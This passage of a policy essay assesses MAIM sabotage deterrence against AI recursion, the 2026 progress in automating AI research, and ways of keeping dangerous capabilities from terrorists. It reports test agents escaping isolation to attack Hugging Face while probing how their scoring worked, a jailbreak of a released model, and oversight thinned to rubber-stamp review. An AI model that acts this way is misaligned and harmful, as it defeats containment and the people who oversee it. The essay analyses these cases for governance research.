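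The best reply for MAIM's defenders is that nobody has to give up the whole programme. Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the threat of sabotage to especially risky methods, above all recursion, and leave the rest of AI development alone. Suppose a state that gives up recursion loses only 2. It should then hold back when 70 − 80p is less than −2, that is, when sabotage has more than a 90 percent chance of succeeding. The objection therefore no longer rules out deterrence entirely.

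It is less clear that the sacrifice would be as small as 2. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion, presumably because they expect a lot from it. If the sacrifice were 6, the required success rate would be 95 percent. The government would also have to impose the sacrifice on private companies, and MIRI suggests that officials may see intervening as the risky choice, since it could destroy their country's chance of winning.

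Other changes to the numbers matter more. If sabotage only delays the project and the racer still expects a gain of 20 after rebuilding, racing beats holding back whatever the success rate of sabotage, which is why the dispute over delay is so important. But if the state thinks it has a 30 percent chance of losing control, an unhindered race is worth only 10, and a success rate above 60 percent is enough to deter it if only recursion is at stake. If that chance is one in three, the race is worth nothing even without interference. A government that took loss of control seriously would therefore need little deterring, but sabotage would have to be almost perfect to deter one that did not.

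Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if a state races anyway. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would show everyone else what it intended. That seems right, although the protection would also make sabotage less likely to work. MIRI also concedes that governments are often cautious. A government facing a high chance of losing a huge investment might hold back even when racing was the better choice on average.

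A more radical game-theoretic objection treats the payoff from victory as unlimited, because superintelligence might bring endless abundance as well as power. Any chance of success then outweighs every finite loss, and no threat can deter. But this reasoning would justify almost any gamble, and losing control could also be an unlimited loss, which would leave the expected payoff undefined. The objection is harder to dismiss if the prize is very large but finite. If the prize is worth 10,000 instead of 100, sabotage must succeed more than 99.9 percent of the time to deter the leader, even if only recursion is at stake. MAIM's advocates need the prize to be enormous, since otherwise rivals would not risk a confrontation to stop the leader from winning it, but a larger prize also makes the leader harder to deter.

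### When the rival might race anyway

The example gives holding back a fixed value, but in practice this depends on what the other side does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds a formal model around this point and compares a race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a state is indifferent between striking first and waiting when the value of winning equals

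V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance that a first strike destroys the other side's arsenal, D is the damage from a nuclear war, and I is the upfront cost of striking. With invented values of 10 for I, 1,000 for D and one half for π, the state would need a prize of more than 1,020 to make it strike. If the damage doubles, the threshold rises to 2,020. If the chance of a successful first strike falls to one in ten, with the damage at its original 1,000, the threshold rises to 9,100. Terrible weapons that survive an attack therefore make for caution.

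In the model of the AGI race, the damage from a global catastrophe, D, has no effect on the threshold. A state that waits doesn't reduce the chance of a catastrophe, because its rival may cause one anyway, so the expected damage is no reason to wait. In the earlier example, the loss of 200 counted against racing because holding back avoided it. If a rival will race regardless and is just as likely to lose control, holding back avoids very little of that loss.

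MAIM's advocates answer that a state can hold back and also sabotage a rival that doesn't. Holding back would then reduce the danger, but only as far as the sabotage works. So each state must be confident that it can stop others and also fear that they can stop it.

Katzke and Futerman model the same choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it suspects that the other will. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off. They think informed governments face a trust dilemma because the winner of a race would still have to survive a possible war, keep control of the AI and avoid tyranny at home.

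If Katzke and Futerman are right, states mainly lack assurance that their rivals will not race. A threat of sabotage could provide it if each side could see that the other was deterred, but secret intrusions into each other's datacenters could easily look like preparations for a race and make matters worse. Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement that both sides can verify. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to such proposals that governments will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would give them one.

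### Whether states act as the theory predicts

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a regime much like MAIM, in which the fear of sabotage leads countries to police themselves and avoid provocative AI development. The paper says only that this regime "may be a default". The most obvious place to look for such restraint is the United States, since it is ahead in AI.

There is little sign that the threat of sabotage is deterring the United States. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration has said it intends to pursue "global AI dominance", and in September 2026 the president still said that whoever wins AI wins. "Dominance" may mean little more than market leadership, and politicians' slogans are poor evidence of secret plans, but a government that expected a bid for supremacy to provoke sabotage would have good reason not to advertise one. American opponents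 of regulation have also warned about losing ground to competitors, which is the fear that drives a race. A deterred government would be at least as worried about what its competitors might do if it got too far ahead.

The United States does not act much like a country worried enough to sabotage a rival's AI projects either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Officials would be unlikely to allow this if they thought a Chinese superintelligence threatened their country's survival. They may feel safe. Mazarr says American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay ahead.

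As of the summer of 2026, Washington had not adopted the kind of clear public doctrine that the TIME essay called for. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, recommends a national AI deterrence strategy, which it says would fill "a significant gap in U.S. strategy". The proposed strategy would use sanctions and diplomatic penalties to discourage other states from stealing American models or attacking American AI infrastructure. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on such attacks remaining possible.

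The evidence about China is thinner. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who blames the story of such a race almost entirely on people and organisations linked to the United States. They also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, so this may be changing. Mazarr adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual, expect no imminent moment of great strategic disadvantage, and think that using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model.

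These are Western accounts of Chinese opinion, and a government planning covert sabotage would not discuss it in public. But they count against the claim that Chinese analysts already reason as Hendrycks and Khoja suppose. A state that sees the competition as slow and broad has no particular project it urgently needs to stop.

In April 2025, MIRI asked why no one was yet seeing threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Covert sabotage might go unnoticed, but a threat works only if its target knows about it.

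MAIM's defenders can reasonably say that the theory has not yet been tested, because it concerns what states will do when a rival gets close to superintelligence. This defence gets weaker as AI does more of the work of building AI. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-reinforcing improvement are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. If they are right, rivals should already be growing alarmed, but so far the United States has been selling China more chips.

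## Can deterrence prevent loss of control, and where would the line be drawn?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe three kinds of loss of control. Deterrence can prevent at most the one that begins with an intelligence recursion, because in the other two a rival government has little to threaten.

### Three ways to lose control

Gradual dependence on AI reinforces itself. A company that lets AI handle its paperwork soon needs more AI to keep pace with competitors that did the same. People lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and switching the systems off becomes about as disruptive as switching off the power grid.

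Dependence may also weaken the threat of sabotage. Once a country's hospitals and banks rely on its datacenters, a rival that disables a datacenter could disrupt those services as well as an AI project, and would have to expect a much harsher response.

Someone could also release a harmful AI agent on purpose. ChaosGPT, an early agent told to cause harm, achieved nothing. A far more capable agent told to survive and spread might fund itself by stealing cryptocurrency, as North Korea does, and copy itself into datacenters around the world. A rival would then be unable to stop it by disabling a single project.

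A recursion, by contrast, needs a frontier developer, a great many chips, and a government that could order the developer to stop but doesn't.

### Why a recursion might outrun its safeguards

To illustrate the speed of a recursion, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does AI research, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. On the Lawfare podcast, Hendrycks described 100,000 copies.

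Safeguards would have to keep up with generations of AI that last about five weeks instead of the usual year, and the measures that controlled one generation might not control the next. Developers could train the AIs to defer to humans, cut them off from the internet and have other AIs check their code. But developers could not safely rehearse the later stages, because a failed rehearsal might itself be the disaster. They would also have to rely on the AIs for much of the work of improving the safeguards. Thorough human review would help, but it would slow the AIs to human speed and lose most of the advantage that made the recursion attractive.

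Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that losing control would be "highly likely and the default" in a full-speed recursion, though this is a judgement rather than a finding.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the risk of losing control with one that the Manhattan Project took. Some of its scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how large a chance of this would be acceptable. Compton answered three in a million. Calculations put the real risk below that, and the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit percentage if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. A 10 percent risk is about 33,000 times Compton's limit. The total risk also grows if several states take it. If five independent attempts each carried a 10 percent risk, the chance of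 at least one going wrong would be 41 percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to stay near Compton's threshold. In practice this amounts to a ban on recursion, because nobody today could show that a recursion had less than a three-in-a-million chance of going wrong. The physicists of 1945 could calculate the danger from theory, whereas AI researchers, as Hendrycks and colleagues complain, mostly proceed by trial and error.

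Without deterrence, a state starts a recursion if it finds the danger acceptable. Under MAIM, any rival that finds the danger unacceptable can try to stop the project, so the most cautious of the great powers sets the limit for all of them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a state's allies would be gravely concerned, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten them too. One of the best arguments for MAIM is that it does not require anyone to convince the most reckless government that recursion is dangerous.

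But deterrence requires at least one powerful government to be cautious. A rival preparing its own recursion might object to losing the race far more than to the danger. The threat of sabotage could also make matters worse if it failed to prevent a recursion, because a government that expected sabotage would have reason to hurry and work in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest corrupting a model's weights as one form of sabotage, but this might damage whatever kept the model under control as well as its abilities.

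### Recursion as the red line

As an example of a red line, Hendrycks has offered a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. A defender of the paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, stressed that this is an application of AI. A state could therefore have models capable of recursion without crossing the line, as long as it didn't use them this way. The line is also more definite than "AGI", which Hendrycks and Khoja reject as a vacuous threshold.

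David Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, tests this line against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of them concern the red line:

1. The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing it.
2. The deterring state can monitor it.
3. The deterring state can communicate it clearly.

The other conditions are those on means, will and payoff discussed earlier, plus a rival that responds to costs and benefits at all. Abecassis illustrates the scheme with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Washington is deliberately vague about how it would respond, but the red line is the start of a large-scale attack, which would be hard to miss.

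The start of a recursion might be easy to miss. AI already helps researchers to build AI, and Abecassis expects this help to increase smoothly. Like Wildeford and Delaney, he therefore expects "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small for any one of them to justify a response. At some point assisted research becomes fully autonomous, but a foreign government may be unable to tell when.

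Abecassis also thinks the line comes too late. Waiting until a recursion is running means waiting until the last possible moment, and the breakout time from there to a decisive weapon might be too short for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days or weeks. A breakout that short could still follow a long period of gradual progress.

Drawing the line earlier, at models capable of recursion, creates other difficulties. A model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, whether or not its developer intended that. Developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to make it more capable after training. Abecassis would therefore put the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters, and accept the loss of some of AI's benefits.

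### Time and ambiguity

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time. But a period of months may give them less time than it seems. If research is running at ten times its usual pace, more than a year's worth of ordinary progress happens while a government spends six weeks confirming its intelligence and arguing about the response. The projections are also uncertain. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that it may be difficult to detect an extreme "intelligence explosion" in advance, or to rule one out.

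Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Many laws require people to act "reasonably" without defining the word, and people adjust their behaviour anyway. Tax law mostly avoids such vague standards, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe it as particularly fragile, presumably because exact rules encourage people to look for gaps. Vagueness is a good answer to salami slicing, because a state that doesn't know where the line is cannot safely stop just short of it.

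Still, a recursion differs from both analogies. When a cyberattack blacks out a city, everyone knows something has happened and can only doubt whether it was bad enough to cross the line, whereas governments might disagree about whether a recursion was happening at all. A court can also settle a dispute between two people about what was reasonable, but no court has that authority over the United States and China.

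Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on continuing talks between governments instead. If the talks failed, the other side would learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it had crossed a line. This works only if the target notices the sabotage, but Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some methods partly because the target might not. Training runs go wrong unpredictably anyway, which helps hide sabotage. A state that wanted to send a warning would have to give up some of that concealment.

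In their last reply, they accept that recursion may be too close to superintelligence to serve as the line. If so, they say, inspections and other transparency measures would let states commit to earlier lines with more margin for error. MIRI's essay had already called this kind of reasoning circular. The threat of sabotage is meant to get states to accept inspections, but a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it would need those inspections to detect.

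The problem is probably less circular than that. Spies could supply enough evidence for a mild threat, the threat could gain a little access, and that access could support a stronger threat. But states could draw the safer, earlier lines only after the regime had been working for a while.

### How far automation had got by November 2026

No company had announced a fully autonomous recursion by November 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI had published measurements of how much AI research they were handing to AI.

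Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where an AI would find a problem, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy the solution without humans. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the work had reached AL5. Anthropic based these ratings on its internal records, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact share.

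Hendrycks's red line was a fleet of thousands of agents doing fully automated research. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so Anthropic already has a fleet of that size and remains within the line only because its research is not fully automated.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would also work under human supervision, so OpenAI could reach this goal without crossing the red line as Hendrycks and colleagues define it.

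A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautioned that some of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Results also varied widely by type of task. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that agents handled 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models.

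OpenAI also asked its researchers who had supplied the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the team responsible for the first and largest stage of training credited every idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, members of the same team described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited every idea they named to people. This is what salami slicing would look like from inside the company, even if nobody there intended it.

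The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. On 5 November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

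OpenAI's own index suggests a much smaller change. The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI measured progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year since late 2024 estimated by the research group Epoch AI, whose index OpenAI adapted. Different tests may explain much of the gap between the two companies, but a foreign government judging the pace of American progress would reach very different conclusions depending on which company's figures it used.

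Faster AI progress does not necessarily keep accelerating, either. Suppose that one doubling of AI capability takes 12 months, and that each further doubling needs twice as much research as the last. If each doubling makes research 1.5 times faster, the next one takes 16 months and the one after that about 21, so progress slows down. If each doubling makes research three times faster, the next takes 8 months and the one after that a little over 5. In theory, infinitely many such doublings would fit within three years, though in reality some necessary input would run out first.

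These numbers are invented, but they show why we can learn little from one measured acceleration, which could be the start of either sequence. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR introduced a paper that models whether the real feedback could become strong enough to sustain itself.

### When a rival would have had to act

If China had adopted recursion as its red line at the start of 2026 and reviewed the evidence every six months, it would have found Claude leading almost none of Anthropic's research in February and a quarter of it in August. In August, China could have attacked a company for letting AI do supervised work, which the red line permits, or waited until humans had left the process altogether, which is the late stage that worries Abecassis.

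AI's first highly significant, fully autonomous contribution to the most important parts of training may be a better trigger for a rival than either ordinary assistance or a full recursion, since it would come after the former and before the latter. METR found that AI could not yet make such contributions. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and METR took this to imply that such contributions could come soon.

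But this trigger would be very hard to observe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that outsiders need evidence from within the companies. METR had that evidence and still gave a wide range for the speedup. Anthropic then removed from the public version most of what METR had found most informative, partly because it did not want to give other developers a roadmap. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. A rival that relied on public documents would therefore have underestimated the acceleration unless its spies had supplied better information.

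"Fully autonomous" could also become a technicality. A company could keep a human formally in charge long after that person had stopped understanding the work, and the recursion would then be permitted but scarcely any safer. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this danger in the armed forces, where a "human in the loop" may end up just clicking "accept". At Anthropic, Mint reports, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity for further review each week, and about 50 of the most serious reach a human. That may be a sensible way to use people's time, but it means that people see few of the flagged records.

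Companies have a strong incentive to drift that way. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, although the company expects people to keep setting its direction. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* describes a survey that asked 101 OpenAI research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's people or 30 percent of its computing power.

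This closely resembles the gradual dependence that Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a separate danger, and it is happening where a recursion would begin. They propose deterring recursion because a government can decide whether to start one. If companies slide into it through many small delegations, there may be no such decision to deter until very late. I think this would be the most serious objection to the red line even if every recursion took years.

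OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. A government could forbid its companies to hand those decisions over to AI, and a rival could threaten to respond if the government allowed it. This line would be more definite than one drawn at autonomy in general, but crossing it would be no easier to detect from abroad.

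Governments could also set the red line at a number. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that include the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62 percent more than in September. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000. Any limit on such a figure would be arbitrary, but so are speed limits, and drivers can still follow them. Gradual progress therefore doesn't rule out a clear red line. But both sides would have to be able to measure the figure, and CSET describes the present evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

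### Accidents that cross no line

In the July 2026 attack, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation the following month found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI didn't find out until the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out.

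OpenAI lost control of the agents for a time, which falls far short of the permanent loss that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. But the case fails Abecassis's first condition, because the unwanted outcome occurred without anyone crossing the red line. Nobody was bidding for supremacy, and the agents were not designing their successors. A Chinese threat to sabotage OpenAI could not have deterred the attack, since OpenAI had not decided to launch it. At most, such a threat might have given Washington another reason to demand more careful testing.

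Accidents like this could also set off the sabotage that MAIM is supposed to keep orderly. If the agents had entered a Chinese laboratory's systems, the intrusion would have closely resembled the covert cyberattacks on the lower steps of the escalation ladder. OpenAI could not have explained the intrusion during the first week because it did not yet know what had happened.

Fear of losing control did lead to calls for restraint. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that safety work could catch up. METR's assessment, which continued until late October, found Anthropic still improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, ETV Bharat reports, though a few weeks was not long for the essay to change the company's course. Still, the episode fits Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that competition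 can override caution even among people who take the danger seriously, and it is a reason to want some outside pressure. But in 2026 that pressure would have had to target supervised research, which Hendrycks and colleagues' red line allows.

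## How are dangerous capabilities to be kept from terrorists?

A terrorist cell may have only a rented room and a laptop to sabotage, and its members may be willing to die. If they released a pathogen, investigators might never find out who did it, so even a government that wanted revenge might have no target. Hendrycks writes in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a commentary he posted when the paper came out, that non-state actors "cannot be subject to robust deterrence".

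Terrorists are also far more numerous than the two governments that a standoff between great powers has to restrain. If a thousand people had the means to start a pandemic and threats deterred 99.9 percent of them, one would still be undeterred on average. The plan therefore relies on nonproliferation to keep terrorists from getting the means.

### The feared attacks

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about attackers releasing an engineered pathogen or hacking infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. AI could guide people through work that now requires specialists. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage in both cases. A pathogen spreads by itself, whereas defenders have to recognise it, develop a vaccine and deliver that vaccine to billions of people. A hacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and many utilities run old software that they rarely update.

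The argument is stronger for biology than for software, because defenders can also use AI to find software flaws, and a fix can reach millions of computers within days. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting such flaws. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company at first gave Mythos only to selected partners so that they could secure critical software.

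However, a repair protects only those who install it. In a 2026 essay for Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, quotes the director of the US National Security Agency as confirming that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, presumably in an authorised test. If the quotation is accurate, a small water company has little chance of keeping such a model out.

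Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway as a warning. Sceptics of the biological danger can point to how badly terrorists have done so far. One reader of Hendrycks's commentary drew the opposite lesson from the attack, because the group behind it spent a great deal of time making the gas and killed 13 people, about as many as a lone gunman might. But the attack also supports the warning, since the group had money and wanted to kill on a large scale, and it mostly lacked skill. Researchers have begun to measure how much of that skill AI can supply.

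### How much AI helps a novice

The best laboratory evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial run in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, all had minimal laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus. Half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

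A difference of one person is very weak evidence. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So these models probably helped a little and are unlikely to have helped enormously.

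The details fit that reading. People with AI got further through the intermediate steps of almost every task. But the models often recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory skill is easier to show than to describe.

The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain their own materials, and worked on the steps separately. But it also understates the danger, because participants had four hours of training in using AI, while a determined group could practise for months. Better models have also come out since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

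AI seems to help much more with work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The review suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues did not find this pattern in the one task that enough people completed for them to check, but they had little data.

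An attack needs both planning and manual work, so the smaller laboratory effect probably matters more for now. This is somewhat reassuring about the chatbots of mid-2025, but much less so about later ones.

### Tracking chips

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three ways to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists: tracking AI chips, guarding model weights, and building safeguards into the models that developers offer to customers.

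Governments would treat advanced chips much as they treat the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. Sellers would need a licence to export them, and officials would keep records of who owned each chip and verify that owners had scrapped the ones they retired. Inspectors would visit datacenters, which tamper-evident cameras would monitor around the clock. Smugglers would face stricter enforcement and larger penalties.

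The chips could also help confirm where they are. In one method, a chip answers a signal from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. If its owner registered it at a location farther away than that, someone has moved it. Hendrycks writes that manufacturers could add some security features of this general kind by updating the chips' built-in software, without an expensive redesign.

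In his commentary, Hendrycks separates denying chips to terrorists from denying them to powerful states. He expects the great powers, out of self-interest, to cooperate in keeping chips from terrorists, just as the United States benefits when Russia knows where its own bomb material is. The recent loosening of American controls on chip exports to China therefore does not contradict this part of the plan. It does make the plan depend more on China, because Chinese officials are best placed to track the chips once they arrive.

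Chip tracking could keep a group from training a frontier model or running thousands of hacking agents. It would do much less to stop someone from asking a model for advice, which takes very little computing. The heaviest AI user in Hong and colleagues' trial used 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in eight weeks, which would cost $21 at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens. No chip-tracking system could detect use on that scale, so preventing a small group from getting help with a pathogen depends mostly on the other two measures.

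### Guarding weights, and the copy that gets away

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Specialists grade the security of weights on a scale that runs up to SL5, which is meant to withstand a powerful state. Hendrycks gives much higher priority to SL3 or SL4 than to SL5, because he considers them sufficient against terrorists and disloyal employees. He calls security against states a "remarkably daunting task". Many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries, and many others would fail a security clearance.

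Hendrycks and colleagues also think that protecting an AI project against a superpower would be escalatory, because MAIM depends on rivals being able to watch and sabotage each other's projects. They therefore want developers to keep model weights from terrorists while accepting that China can probably steal them.

This would be consistent if weights stolen by China spread no further. The Chinese government does not want to arm terrorists and has strong reasons to secure its copy. After 1991 the United States paid to secure nuclear material in the former Soviet Union because it feared thieves more than Moscow. A similar arrangement for stolen weights is harder to imagine, since the United States would be helping China guard what China had stolen.

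Each additional copy of a model must be guarded. Suppose each holder has a 5 percent chance a year of letting the weights leak. The chance of at least one leak in five years is 23 percent with one holder and 64 percent with four. The 5 percent figure is invented, and a careful state might do far better, but the original developer cannot control how careful a thief is. The developer might not even know about the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas an inventory would show that a kilogram of plutonium was missing.

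Nuclear history contains a discouraging example. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. An AI model's weights would be easier to pass on, because they fit on a few hard drives, while centrifuges take factories and years of work to build.

The division between terrorists and superpowers also leaves out the small pariah states that the paper counts among the rogue actors. Security that stops a terrorist cell might not stop North Korea's government hackers. A developer that wanted to keep its weights from all the rogue actors would need protection close to the level that the paper considers impractical.

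The uneven protection probably holds against direct theft by terrorists, but it weakens each time a state steals a copy. The plan would be more convincing if it gave rivals a way to reassure each other about the copies they had taken.

### Safeguards on models that anyone can use

A terrorist could subscribe to a commercial model instead of stealing one, so developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check both requests and responses. They can also vet their customers, so that a virologist at a known institution gets answers that an anonymous user doesn't. Hendrycks compares these measures to the screening that companies do before they manufacture DNA to order.

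Before releasing a model, developers can test how much it adds to what people could already find online, since a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses internet access as the baseline for a model that its developer had not yet released. The study covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams of non-experts.

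The release of Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public, strained this approach in June 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), questions about cybersecurity and biology went to a different model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also released Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 without some of the safeguards, to a much smaller group.

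Three days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

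The government believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. Gold reports that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replies that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this account. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust.

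According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, ending an 18-day suspension.

Anthropic said in its statement that it suspects no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. That concession matters more than who was right about this particular jailbreak. Anthropic tries instead to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop and to catch people who use them, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. These defences might well stop an amateur, but they would be less likely to stop a patient group that needed only a few good answers.

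Nationality was also a crude test for keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists. The order shut out a foreign engineer at Anthropic but would have let an American extremist keep his subscription if the company had been able to tell American users from foreign ones. Anthropic claimed that other companies' models could do the same things. If so, switching off one model denied terrorists very little. The government did ask OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners. Gold describes the episode as a sign that the United States had no consistent rules for such cases.

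Still, the order worked within hours because the weights were on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented. If Anthropic had published the weights, nobody could have recalled Fable 5.

### The ban on publishing a virologist

For that reason, the one explicit prohibition in Hendrycks and colleagues' plan is on releasing the weights of an AI with the abilities of an expert virologist. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, which otherwise rejects a simple choice between open and closed models, explains that nobody can contain an open-weight model after its release and that users can retrain it to get around its safeguards. Developers also can't check customers or monitor use, because users run the model on their own machines.

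The prohibition is narrow enough that a developer could comply with it and still publish a model that excelled at hacking into power stations. It also does not specify what counts as an expert. Hong and colleagues note that frontier models already outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. By that standard, the best closed models had reached the prohibited level by the time of their trial, though they were far below it if judged by what novices managed to do with them in a laboratory.

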